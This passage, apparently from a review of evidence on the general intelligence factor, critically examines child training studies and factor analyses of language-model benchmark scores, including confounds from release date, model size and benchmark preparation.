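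### Training one ability and testing another

Experiments can avoid most of these problems. If researchers assign training at random, the trained and untrained groups should differ only by chance at the start, and luck on the first test will affect both equally.

*The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills* (Berger, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging experiment for mutualism. Six- and seven-year-olds trained their working memory as part of ordinary school teaching. Their working memory improved substantially, as did their geometry, fluid intelligence and ability to suppress impulses. According to the working paper, the improvements in other abilities appeared gradually and were fully visible only after 12 to 13 months. Three years after the training, the trained children were about 16 percentage points more likely to enter the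 academic track of secondary school.

If the gain in geometry came only from mental components that both tests share, training those components should have raised both scores at once. The delayed, gradual improvement fits better with the idea that children with better working memory learn more from the following year of lessons. However, the experiment trained only working memory, so it cannot show whether learning geometry also improves working memory.

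Many other training studies have found little or no transfer. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, whose title states its result, also describes a British study in which 11,430 people did cognitive exercises online for six weeks. They improved on every task they practised but on none of the others. Richey, Phillips and colleagues (2014), in *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?*, found that training improved people's working memory but not their ability to solve analogies. An influential early experiment reported gains in intelligence after 8 to 19 days of working-memory training. But *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* explains that the experiment compared the trained groups with people who did no training, so motivation or expectations could account for some of the difference.

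In *Beyond Structure and Change*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) had 155 children aged about five to seven practise controlling their attention in 30 sessions, roughly one every two weeks. They fitted 64 models to test for transfer to abilities the children had not practised, and found no effect that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The study had no control group, so it could not have measured the effect of the training cleanly. But the training lasted more than a year, and a strong effect on other abilities should still have been detectable.

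Stine-Morrow, Manavbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Looking for transfer in all the wrong places*, suggest one reason why studies usually fail to find transfer. Researchers typically test an unpractised skill once, right after training, so they see only people's first encounter with it. Mutualism predicts that improving one ability will help people learn others later, which such a test would miss. The gradual gains among Berger's schoolchildren support this explanation, but a theory whose effects take a year to appear is also harder to disprove with a short experiment.

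Training one ability can probably help others grow, at least in young children who are learning a great deal at school. The evidence depends heavily on one experiment, and there is much less reason to expect this effect from a few weeks of practice.

### Does the general factor strengthen with age?

Mutualism also implies that tests should load more heavily on the general factor as children grow up. Investment theory suggests the opposite, because children apply their general ability to different subjects, so their skills become less correlated.

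Gignac (see the previous section) found little sign of such strengthening, but he compared different people at each age. In *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025) instead analysed scores from the same 17,979 American children, who took tests up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade.

They fitted a bifactor model with a specific factor for each subject. The table gives the loadings at the start of kindergarten and the end of fifth grade, except for science, which was first tested in the spring of kindergarten.

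| Test | General, first | General, last | Specific, first | Specific, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.88 | 0.84 | −0.03 | 0.38 |
| Reading | 0.81 | 0.83 | −0.01 | 0.37 |
| Science | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Card sorting | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Repeating numbers backwards | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

The general loadings showed no consistent trend, while the specific loadings rose steeply for every test except science. At the start of kindergarten, almost none of the variance in mathematics scores came from lasting differences specific to mathematics. By fifth grade, the specific factor accounted for about 14 percent of the variance (a loading of 0.38, squared).

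This fits investment theory better than the basic mutualism model. As the previous section explained, couplings strong enough to form the general factor by the age of five also make the final correlations far too high, which weakens the argument that mutualism had already formed the factor by then. Bardach and colleagues suggest the two theories might be combined, with abilities helping one another while children also invest in particular subjects.

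There are reasons to interpret the rising loadings cautiously. Each subject had only one test, so a specific factor may reflect the quirks of that test as well as ability in the subject. The card-sorting task changed from physical cards to a computer version in second grade, when its specific loading rose from 0.11 to 0.39. Each specific factor also covers all seven occasions, but test scores usually resemble scores from nearby years more than those from distant ones, which alone might lower the loadings for the earliest and latest occasions. All five specific loadings did drop in fifth grade, although not significantly. When the researchers added direct links between successive scores on the same test, the loadings generally became smaller, and several for card sorting were no longer significant.

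### Differences between children and change within a child

All the theories in this section are about how each child develops, but most of the evidence is about how children differ from one another. Patterns within one person can differ from patterns across people, as they did in the daily tests of young adults described in the first section.

Psychologists call a process ergodic if the pattern of differences between people matches the pattern of change within each person. Demetriou and colleagues looked for such a match over longer periods, in four studies of Greek-speaking children and adolescents.

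Their most useful evidence on this point comes from 313 children in Cyprus, who were about 6 to 11 years old at the start and did nine tasks once a year for three years. Between children, the tasks correlated at 0.127 on average. To measure change within children, the researchers compared each child's scores with that child's own three-year average. These deviations correlated at only 0.027. The pairs of tasks that correlated more strongly between children also tended to correlate more strongly within them (the two sets of correlations were themselves correlated at 0.45).

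Children's overall standing was stable, with scores on the first component correlating at 0.71 across the two years. But children who improved more than expected in the first year were no more likely to do so in the second. For attention, working memory and both kinds of reasoning, the correlations between the two years' gains were all between −0.06 and 0. A general factor that captures much of a child's current standing may therefore be of very little use in predicting how fast that child will improve.

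The study also tested coupling fairly directly. The researchers examined whether a child's level in each of four areas predicted later levels in the other three, after accounting for the child's earlier level in the area being predicted. They tested 24 such effects over the two years, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. This counts against mutualism, especially since Sorjonen and colleagues say this kind of method tends to produce false couplings. But the correction makes small effects hard to detect, and the tasks didn't include vocabulary or any other test of knowledge.

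Two of the other studies need more careful reading because much of their data is simulated. They tested 425 and 268 children, but only twice, a year apart. Demetriou and colleagues then used a model to generate eight more waves of scores, along with hundreds of artificial children. In the generated data, for example, gains in different abilities go together at ages four and five and are nearly unrelated by ten and eleven. This pattern mostly reflects the model's assumptions, so it is weak evidence for strong mutual help in early childhood. By the tenth wave, about 60 percent of the generated scores in the smaller study were outside the range of the real children's scores.

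The real scores from these studies agree with the results from Cyprus. In the larger study, after adjustment for age and gender, abilities correlated at about 0.16 between children, while one-year changes correlated at about 0.06. In the attention-training study, where the children did three similar tasks in every session, the correlations were 0.72 between children and 0.46 within them. Frequent testing on closely related tasks therefore shows more shared change, but still less than the differences between children would suggest.

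Measurement noise probably explains some of the weakness of the correlations within children. A gain is the difference between two imperfect scores, so it is usually less reliable than either of them, and unreliable measures cannot correlate strongly. If a single *g* grew at very different speeds in different children, all of a child's abilities should speed up and slow down together, and they mostly did not. Weak correlations between gains made in the same year are easier to reconcile with mutualism, which predicts that abilities help each other later. The lack of effects from one year to the next is harder to reconcile with it.

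### What would separate the theories

More rounds of testing would help to separate luck from real change, but the clearest evidence would come from an experiment for which the theories predict different results. It would train vocabulary in one randomly chosen group and reasoning in another, while a third group did equally engaging activities that train neither. The researchers would need to use several tests of each ability and keep testing for at least a year after the training.

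| Theory | After a lasting gain in vocabulary | After a lasting gain in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Reasoning does not change | Vocabulary does not change |
| Overlapping components | Reasoning rises at once, if the tests share the trained components | Vocabulary rises at once, if the tests share the trained components |
| Investment theory | Reasoning does not change | Vocabulary grows faster afterwards |
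| Mutualism | Reasoning grows faster afterwards | Vocabulary grows faster afterwards |

One complication is that the training might raise *g* itself, if *g* exists. Other abilities should then improve in proportion to their loadings on *g*, including ones with no obvious connection to the training. The researchers would therefore need to include unrelated tests, such as memory for melodies or mental rotation. If only the abilities that plausibly use vocabulary or reasoning improved, and did so gradually, a rise in *g* would be a poor explanation.

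## What factor studies of AI models have found

Factor studies of language models began as Spearman did in 1904, with a matrix of test scores and a search for what the tests had in common. Of two early studies, both from 2023, one found three factors and the other found one.

### The early studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public test suite for language models. The models ranged from the original GPT-3 of 2020 to systems released in January 2023, so all of them are now obsolete. Most pairs of tasks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.56. The Hull method, which chooses the number of factors by balancing how well a solution fits against how many factors it needs, suggested three.

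One study of language models found three factors, labelled comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Summarising BBC articles loaded on comprehension, while maths problems and abstract pattern matching loaded on reasoning. Language modelling covered predicting the next piece of ordinary text. The factors explained 33, 31 and 17 percent of the variance, respectively. Reasoning correlated at 0.51 with comprehension but at only 0.22 with language modelling.

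Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models are not monolithic. The fit was poor, as one would expect from 29 models and 351 correlations, although a Bayesian analysis better suited to small samples gave factors with the same three interpretations. But finding three factors does not rule out a large general component, and we can work out how large it must be. The first principal component captures at least as much variance as a total that weights every test equally. For *k* tests with an average correlation of *r*, this gives

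first-component share ≥ *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*

In these data, the first component must explain at least 0.56 + 0.44/27, or 58 percent, of the variance. That is more than it explains in most human test batteries, despite the study's conclusion that ability is not monolithic.

Instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests and answering questions, helped to separate the factors. Eight of the 29 models had this training, and they tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50).

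*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) reported a single factor across all 1,232 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Ilić started with 60 multiple-choice subtests, 57 from MMLU, an exam covering subjects from virology to world religions. Random guessing would score about 25 percent, so Ilić removed every subtest on which fewer than 80 percent of the models reached 26 percent. That left 22 subtests, 19 from MMLU. Scores on these subtests had an average correlation of 0.84, and one factor explained 85.4 percent of the variance. In a separate set of 88 models and the 10 tests of GLUE, an older language-understanding benchmark, one factor explained 85 percent of the variance.

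Parallel analysis suggested a second factor in the leaderboard data, but three other rules suggested only one. Ilić rejected the second factor because it correlated at 0.80 with the first, added less than 2 percentage points of explained variance, and was the main factor only for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid repeating popular misconceptions. That was reasonable for this battery, but TruthfulQA was the subtest least like an exam, and a battery with five such tests might well have produced a factor for them.

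Ilić also repeatedly drew two separate sets of ten subtests and found that their general factors correlated at 0.99. This resembles Thorndike's evidence that *g* depends little on the choice of tests, but it adds little evidence beyond the high average correlation. If all subtests correlate with each other at 0.84, the totals of any two separate sets of ten will correlate at 0.98, regardless of what causes the correlations.

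Many models on the leaderboard are lightly altered copies of others, which makes the sample look larger and more varied than it is. Ilić and Gignac tried to correct for this in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 models in March 2024, removed near-duplicates and models with similar names and the same size, and kept 591. They then compared these models' scores on 12 tests, nine of them built from MMLU questions. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, averaging 0.73. For some tests they had first dropped questions on which models with higher totals did no better, which makes positive correlations somewhat more likely.

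The researchers had expected a general factor above four group factors, but that model gave impossible negative variances. Parallel analysis then suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly, and a two-factor model did not fit well either. They settled on a bifactor model with a general factor, one group factor for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. This model fitted acceptably, but they reached it after several attempts on the same data, so it would have to be tested on other data to confirm it.

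In the bifactor model, the general factor explained 65.6 percent of the variance in individual test scores and 94 percent of the variance in the total score (omega hierarchical). The first principal component of the same test scores would capture at least 75 percent of their variance. The general factor's 65.6 percent is lower because the bifactor model assigns some of the variance shared by the knowledge and reading tests to their group factor.

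### Intelligence or achievement?

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai had argued earlier that intelligence involves solving new problems, whereas a language model may mostly be showing what it learned from its training text. If so, the general factor reflects achievement, much as exam results do.

The psychologist Douglas Detterman had raised a similar doubt in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He proposed that experts write a new set of IQ tests for computers. Programmers could supply data and algorithms to suit the tests in the easier version of his challenge, but the computer would have to organise the information itself in the harder one. Ilić and Gignac suggest that modern models may partly meet the harder standard, since developers are not supposed to train on the benchmarks.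 They also point out that models often fail to generalise what they have learned and make mistakes that people easily avoid, and leave the question open.

Factor analysis can't settle whether a general factor across AI models reflects reasoning ability or learned knowledge, because measures of achievement also correlate positively with one another. Most of Spearman's measures in 1904 were school rankings. Training a model on more and better text will probably improve its answers about history, law and medicine together, and that alone could produce a strong general factor across models. The test with the highest loading (0.96) combined algebra, statistics and econometrics questions, which a model might answer by reasoning, from memory, or both.

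Better evidence would come from tasks written after the models were trained and unlike anything in their training data. If the general factor from exam questions predicted performance on those tasks about as well as it predicts performance on other exams, the achievement interpretation would be much harder to defend.

### Eight factors from 44 benchmarks

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, built a broader battery. They tested 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 benchmarks, including sentiment classification, medical questions, summarisation, dialogue, toxicity detection and graduate-level science. Each score was an average over three differently worded prompts. The researchers kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 until these explained 85 percent of the variance, and then applied a varimax rotation. They obtained eight factors:

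- general language understanding
- short entailment problems (does one sentence follow from another?) and bias
- comprehension of long documents
- truthful instruction following
- specialised knowledge in fields such as medicine and law
- social and ethical judgment
- precision and faithfulness to a source
- graduate-level reasoning

Some tests loaded on unexpected factors. TriviaQA and GPQA are both question-answering tests, but TriviaQA loaded mainly on the long-document factor and GPQA on the graduate-level reasoning factor. Mathematics and a summarisation benchmark both loaded on the precision factor, perhaps because small errors matter a lot in both.

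The eight-factor solution changed little when Maimon and colleagues removed some of the data. They measured the angle between the original and recomputed factors, where 0 degrees means no change and 90 degrees means no relation. The angle was at most 2.4 degrees after removing any one benchmark and less than 14 degrees after removing 30 percent of the models. It was much larger, 43 to 60 degrees, when they extracted only six or seven factors.

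Even if the eight factors are stable, some may reflect answer format or scoring rather than ability. Classification tasks mostly loaded on different factors from tasks that require a written answer, and the researchers scored most of the written answers with another language model. Easy benchmarks, on which nearly all models do well, also tended to load on the first factor. The simulation in Revelle's chapter showed that differences in difficulty can create factors even when every item measures the same thing.

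The factors also differ greatly in strength. Nine benchmarks load at 0.78 or more on general language understanding, but the highest loading on social and ethical judgment is 0.38, or 14 percent of that benchmark's variance. The rule of keeping eigenvalues above 1 is especially lenient for a table of this shape. In a table of random numbers with 60 rows and 44 columns, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1, and the eighth largest would be about 1.9. Parallel analysis might have kept fewer than eight factors.

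The result also does not rule out a general factor, because varimax rotation tends to hide one. Maimon and colleagues compared their scores with Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores correlated at 0.73 with the Arena ranking, while a plain average of the benchmark scores correlated at about 0.86. In this small sample, a single average that ignored the factors matched the ranking at least as well as the skill scores did.

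The eight scores show differences that the Arena ranking does not. Two models with nearly identical Arena ratings, 1322 and 1316, had quite different strengths. Across the 13 models, those that scored higher on entailment and bias tended to rank lower in the Arena (a correlation of −0.81). Maimon and colleagues suggest that raters dislike the cautious or rigid answers such models give.

The factor structure may not last. When the researchers fitted the factors to 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct newer models' scores, the error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42. They interpret this as newer models moving within an existing set of skills, but a three- to fourfold increase could equally mean that the relations between the skills are changing.

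### Six structures compared

Most of these studies derived their factors from the data. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead specified six possible factor structures in advance and compared them. It used 4,287 models from a later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and that version's six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions), BBH (a mixture of difficult tasks), MuSR (reasoning about long stories), GPQA (graduate-level science) and hard competition mathematics.

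Researchers analysed answers to individual questions, which allowed each benchmark to have its own factor. Fitting the factor structures to all of the more than 20,000 questions at once was impractical, so they fitted them to 400 random sets of questions and combined the results.

| Structure | Assumption | RMSEA | CFI | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | One factor per benchmark, all uncorrelated | 0.090 | 0.344 | 0.95 |
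| One general factor | A single factor explains every correlation | 0.059 | 0.760 | 0.90 |
| Higher-order | A general factor acts through six benchmark factors | 0.054 | 0.803 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | Six benchmark factors, free to correlate | 0.054 | 0.804 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general factor plus six uncorrelated benchmark factors | 0.049 | 0.843 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | The same, but the benchmark factors may correlate | 0.043 | 0.886 | 0.77 |

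RMSEA measures the mismatch between a structure and the observed correlations. Lower is better, and researchers traditionally accept values up to 0.06. CFI measures how much better the structure fits than a model that assumes no correlations, and the usual standard is at least 0.95. AUC measures how well a structure predicts answers left out of the fitting, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

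The correlated bifactor model fitted the correlations best, but Hardy and colleagues preferred the ordinary bifactor model because it is simpler and predicted held-out answers much better. The ordinary model also fitted significantly better than every simpler structure in all of the random sets. A single general factor was clearly too simple, and independent benchmark factors were far worse at explaining the correlations. None of the six structures reached the usual standard for the comparative fit index (CFI), so even the preferred model describes the data imperfectly.

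More flexible models can fit better even when their groupings are meaningless. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the questions among the benchmark labels and refitted the factor models. The correlated bifactor model's fit barely worsened. Its RMSEA with shuffled labels was 0.049, the same as the ordinary bifactor model's with the correct labels, so much of its advantage came from flexibility. The ordinary bifactor model's RMSEA rose from 0.049 to 0.058, almost as high as the single-factor model's, so by this measure its benchmark factors did depend on the real grouping of the questions.

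Most of those factors were hard to measure, though. In held-out data, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85, where 1 would mean no measurement error. The specific factors for instruction following and mathematics had reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.62, but the other four were below 0.30. Once the general factor is removed, GPQA and BBH measure little else consistently. The six benchmarks therefore provide evidence for roughly one strong dimension and two weaker ones.

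Instruction following also seemed to trade off against reasoning. Models that used a chat template, a standard format for conversations, had much higher IFEval scores and lower MuSR scores after the general factor was accounted for. This compares different models, so it cannot show that adding a chat template to one model would worsen its reasoning.

Hardy and colleagues then re-ranked the models by the general factor, estimated jointly with the effects of size, tuning and who had submitted the model. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, and about 90 percent of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1 percent stayed there. So ranking models by a strong general factor can sort them into broad bands without reliably identifying the best one.

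They also warn that bifactor models tend to exaggerate general factors in human data, and that nobody has established whether the same happens with language models. In simulations by Kan and colleagues, the bifactor model outperformed the higher-order one on data from a network with no general factor, which is another reason not to treat its success here as evidence for causal *g*.

### Why the counts run from one to eight

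The last column below gives the minimum first-component share implied by the average correlation, where the study reports one.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or subtests | Method | Retention rule | Factors | Reported first-factor share | Minimum first-component share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis, oblique rotation | Hull method | 3 | 33%, rotated | 58% |
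| Ilić, Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,232 | 22 | Factor analysis, unrotated | Four rules; parallel analysis overruled | 1 | 85% | 85% |
| Ilić, GLUE | 88 | 10 | Factor analysis, unrotated | Four rules, all agreeing | 1 | 85% | 86% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Bifactor model | Parallel analysis, then model fit | 1 general, 1 group | 66% | 75% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Factor analysis, varimax | Eigenvalues above 1, and 85% of variance | 8 | Not given | Not available |
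| Hardy and colleagues | 4,287 | 6 | Six structures, fitted to single questions | Fit, prediction and simplicity | 1 general, 6 benchmark | Not given | Not available |

The studies disagree partly because of the rules used to decide how many factors to keep. If the factors had to explain 85 percent of the variance, one would have been enough for Ilić's leaderboard data, but Burnell's data would have needed a fourth because three explained only 82 percent.

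The batteries differ even more. MMLU supplied 19 of Ilić's 22 subtests and the questions for nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests, but it was only one of Maimon's 44 benchmarks. When most of a battery comes from a single exam, the first factor will largely reflect what the parts of that exam share. Burnell's language-modelling factor depended mainly on four tasks and probably would not have appeared in a battery without them.

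The spread of ability in the sample also affects the results. Ilić's models ranged from 1 million to 180 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the smallest could do little more than guess. Maimon and colleagues included only instruction-tuned models and excluded any that gave valid answers less than half the time. Their open models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. In a narrower group like this, models differ less in overall ability, so differences between particular skills are easier to see.

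At correlations this high, the choice between factors and components hardly affects the share of variance the first one explains. Ilić found that the general factor and the first component gave nearly the same scores, correlating at 0.99. The choice matters more for later factors. Maimon and colleagues found only moderate agreement, between 0.49 and 0.73, between models' scores on their eight factors and on the matching components. Rotation matters even more, as it did in the dispute between Spearman and Thurstone.

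### Is *g* stronger in machines than in people?

Published figures suggest that abilities are more strongly correlated in AI models than in humans. Ilić and Gignac report an average correlation of 0.73 between tests of AI models, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of human tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* also supports this conclusion, with a general factor that accounts for 75 percent of the variance.

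Some of the gap comes from more accurate measurement. Language models don't get tired, so researchers can give them thousands of questions, which reduces the random error that lowers correlations. The 12 tests had a median reliability of 0.97. For the Wechsler subtests, the official figure is 0.88, but Ilić and Gignac think it is closer to 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. The 12 tests were also nearly all verbal or mathematical, with no spatial puzzles, so a fairer comparison is with the verbal Wechsler subtests, which correlate at 0.55 to 0.60.

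We can estimate what the correlations would be without measurement error by dividing each one by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. This raises the models' average from 0.73 to about 0.80. The human verbal correlations rise to between 0.63 and 0.68 with the official reliability, or between 0.69 and 0.80 with the lower reliability figures. The gap between models and humans shrinks from about 0.25 to at most 0.17, and may disappear.

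The range of ability could account for the rest. Suppose human tests correlate at 0.475, and we assemble a group whose general ability has *v* times the usual variance, leaving everything else about the scores unchanged. The new correlation is

0.475*v* / (0.475*v* + 0.525)

Tripling the variance raises the correlation to 0.73, and multiplying it by just under six raises the correlation to 0.84, the average in Ilić's data. Psychologists could similarly widen the range by testing young children and adults together without adjusting for age, but they normally avoid doing this.

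The leaderboard samples look like mixtures of two groups of models. On the US history test, the median score was 79 percent and the standard deviation was 31 points, and the shape of the distribution suggests that one group could answer the questions and the other could not. If two equally large groups had averages 3.3 within-group standard deviations apart on both of two tests, the tests would have a correlation of 0.73 even if their scores were unrelated within each group.

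Burnell's battery was broader, and the average correlation between its tests was only 0.56. Human correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 rise to between 0.51 and 0.67 after correction for measurement error, so 0.56 is within the human range. The 29 models also varied greatly in size, which should have strengthened their general factor. The evidence therefore does not show that *g* is stronger in machines than in people when the tests are equally varied and the test-takers equally diverse.

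It is unclear what an equally diverse sample of AI models would be. Psychologists can sample adults of a certain age in a certain country, but there is no agreed population of AI models to sample from. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, so removing near-duplicates made little difference. But all three samples mixed very weak models with much stronger ones. The general factor could be considerably smaller on a leaderboard that excluded the weak models, even if the remaining models were unchanged.

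## How much of the pattern comes from release date and model size

Most factor studies of AI models pool models that were released over several years and differ a hundredfold in size, much like a study that tests young children and adults together. Newer and larger models do better on almost every benchmark, so we should expect scores on different benchmarks to correlate even if the skills behind them have nothing else in common.

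### Why AI models are not a natural population

AI developers build each model to beat earlier ones, and they usually succeed on many tasks at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that later releases scored higher on most benchmarks when models could use a large amount of computation on each task. The people in a psychologist's sample, by contrast, grew up separately, and nobody designed them to do well on the tests.

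Models also vary widely in size. The 4,395 models that Kearns (2025) studied in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* range from less than 1 billion to more than 140 billion parameters. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests. It is hard to say how this affects the correlations. If companies hold back models that are strong on some tests and weak on others, the correlations will be stronger, but if they hold back all the weak models, the range of ability will shrink and the correlations will be weaker.

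Many models are closely related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which seems to be a version of the other with vision added, did so 97 percent of the time. In a second set of 349 models, pairs agreed more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size.

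Accurate models also shared more errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies. Overlapping training data could explain this, since most developers train on the same internet text. Questions with misleading wording or a wrong answer key would have the same effect.

Related models do not create a positive manifold by themselves. But if 100 entries on a leaderboard are variants of one model that happens to be good at maths and bad at trivia, the analysis treats that one chance combination as 100 independent observations.

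Developers also know which benchmarks people will use, and they can prepare models for a type of test without showing them the test itself. They might add exam-style questions to the training text, for example, or choose the text that most improves benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) studies the effects of this preparation. Among 56 models, those trained after November 2023 outscored older models trained with the same amount of computation by 7 points on MMLU and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

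The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, and the newer models' lead disappeared. When they gave this training only to copies of the older models, the copies gained a similar lead over the originals. So newer models' scores on both benchmarks rose together at least partly because developers prepared them better for such tests.

### How much date can explain

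*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (a selection of graduate-level science questions). The first principal component captured 90 percent of the variance in these scores.

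To see how much of this came from date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time. Release date explained 47 percent of the variance on GSM8K and 72 percent on GPQA. Taking square roots, GSM8K scores correlate with date at 0.69 and GPQA scores at 0.85. If date were the only connection between the two benchmarks, it would play the part of the factor in a one-factor model, and their correlation would be the product:

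0.69 × 0.85 = 0.58

The two benchmarks would therefore correlate at 0.58 even if their scores were uncorrelated among models released at the same time.

A date trend could also produce a general factor across a whole battery. If release date explained 60 percent of the variance in scores on each of five benchmarks, and the benchmarks had nothing else in common, every pair would correlate at 0.60. The first principal component would then capture 68 percent of the variance, a larger share than in most human test batteries.

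Date adjustment removes the part of each score that the release date predicts. On MATH, for example, the fitted line rises by 34 points a year, so a model released six months after another should score 17 points higher. If it scores only 10 points higher, its adjusted score is 7 points lower than the older model's.

After this adjustment, the first component's share on the five benchmarks fell from 90 to 77 percent. All ten correlations stayed positive, and parallel analysis still kept one factor. On a set of four benchmarks that excluded GPQA and had complete scores for 22 models, the share fell from 93 to 81 percent.

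The average correlation after adjustment for release date was 0.71. Krakauer compares this with 0.82 before adjustment, but the paper also gives 0.82 as the average for a larger set of eight benchmarks. A 90 percent share on five benchmarks with nearly equal weights implies an average of about 0.87 before adjustment. Release date therefore probably accounts for more of the correlation than Krakauer's comparison indicates.

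For some pairs of benchmarks, release date accounts for most of the correlation. GSM8K and GPQA still correlated at 0.47 after adjusting for date, but this applies only to the variance that date leaves unexplained, which is 53 percent for GSM8K and 28 percent for GPQA. It therefore adds 0.47 × √(0.53 × 0.28) = 0.18 to the 0.58 from date. If all these figures describe the same models, about three-quarters of the original correlation of 0.76 comes from date. This pair had the weakest correlation after adjustment, so date matters less for the others.

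A straight-line adjustment may also remove too little. Scores cannot rise above 100 percent, and Krakauer found that an S-shaped curve fit the best MMLU and GPQA scores over time better than a line did. Any bend that several benchmarks share will stay in the adjusted scores and add to their correlation. The sample is also small, and larger ones do not give a precise answer. *One Capability or Many?* found a drop from 74.5 to 59.6 percent of common variance across 96 newer model configurations, but the interval for that change includes zero.

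### What remains after removing the first component

Krakauer also removed the first component itself from the five-benchmark scores, without adjusting for date, to see whether some benchmarks had more in common. The remaining MATH and GPQA scores correlated at 0.59, and the remaining GSM8K and HumanEval scores at 0.53. Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. But seven of the ten correlations were negative, including −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA, and the average correlation was −0.24. Krakauer concludes that the general factor hides trade-offs in which improving in one area comes at the expense of another.

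However, the negative average is a result of arithmetic. Suppose a model scores 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 standard deviations above average on five benchmarks. If the benchmarks have equal weights, removing the first component means subtracting the model's own average of 1.0 from each score, which leaves 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. The remainders always add up to zero, so a model with a positive remainder on one benchmark must have a negative remainder on at least one other.

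We can calculate the average correlation this produces. If each of the five remainders has a variance of *v*, and the average covariance between two of them is *c*, the variance of their sum is 5*v* + 20*c*. The sum is always zero, so its variance must be zero too:

5*v* + 20*c* = 0, so *c*/*v* = −1/4

Five equally weighted tests would therefore have an average leftover correlation of −0.25, regardless of what produced the scores. The weights in Krakauer's data were nearly equal, and the observed average was −0.24.

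This arithmetic does not explain why particular pairs were positive, so the two clusters could still be informative. The same clusters appeared in the date-adjusted scores, where GSM8K correlated at 0.90 with HumanEval, and MATH at 0.86 with GPQA. But even GSM8K and GPQA correlated positively in those scores, so models that were good at grade-school maths for their release date also tended to be good at graduate-level science, which is hard to reconcile with a trade-off.

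The clusters may also reflect difficulty more than different kinds of thinking. MATH and GPQA are harder than GSM8K and HumanEval, which alone could create a false second factor, as in Revelle's simulation. Here, the second component captured only 7 percent of the variance, and parallel analysis did not support keeping it. The correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from 0.92 among seven models released up to March 2024 to 0.13 among seven released over the next six months, although samples this small can easily produce such swings.

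### Has the general factor weakened?

The "fall" in the title of Krakauer's paper refers to an analysis of models from four successive periods, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | First-component share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the last figure to the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. These models might gain more on difficult mathematics than on factual knowledge, which would add a second dimension.

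The 64 percent figure rests on only four models, far too few to show this. In Krakauer's parallel analysis of seven models, the first component captured at least 64 percent of the variance in 5 percent of randomly shuffled datasets. With four models, a figure that high would occur by chance more often. Krakauer accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor.

Saturated benchmarks could also lower the share. When most new models score near the top of a test, the differences between their scores are small and depend more on chance, so they correlate less with scores on other tests.

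When Krakauer instead added the models one at a time in order of release, the share on the same four benchmarks never fell below 90 percent. It peaked at 95.5 percent in early 2024 and ended at 93.3 percent. This analysis has the opposite weakness, because older, weaker models stay in the sample and could hide a change among recent ones.

The paper also reports that the effective number of dimensions on the five benchmarks rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as newer models joined the sample. This measure is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if one component captures all the variance and 5 if all five components are equally large. But the paper gives a first-component share of 90 percent for the complete set of 19 models, which implies a value of about 1.23, and it uses 1.23 elsewhere.

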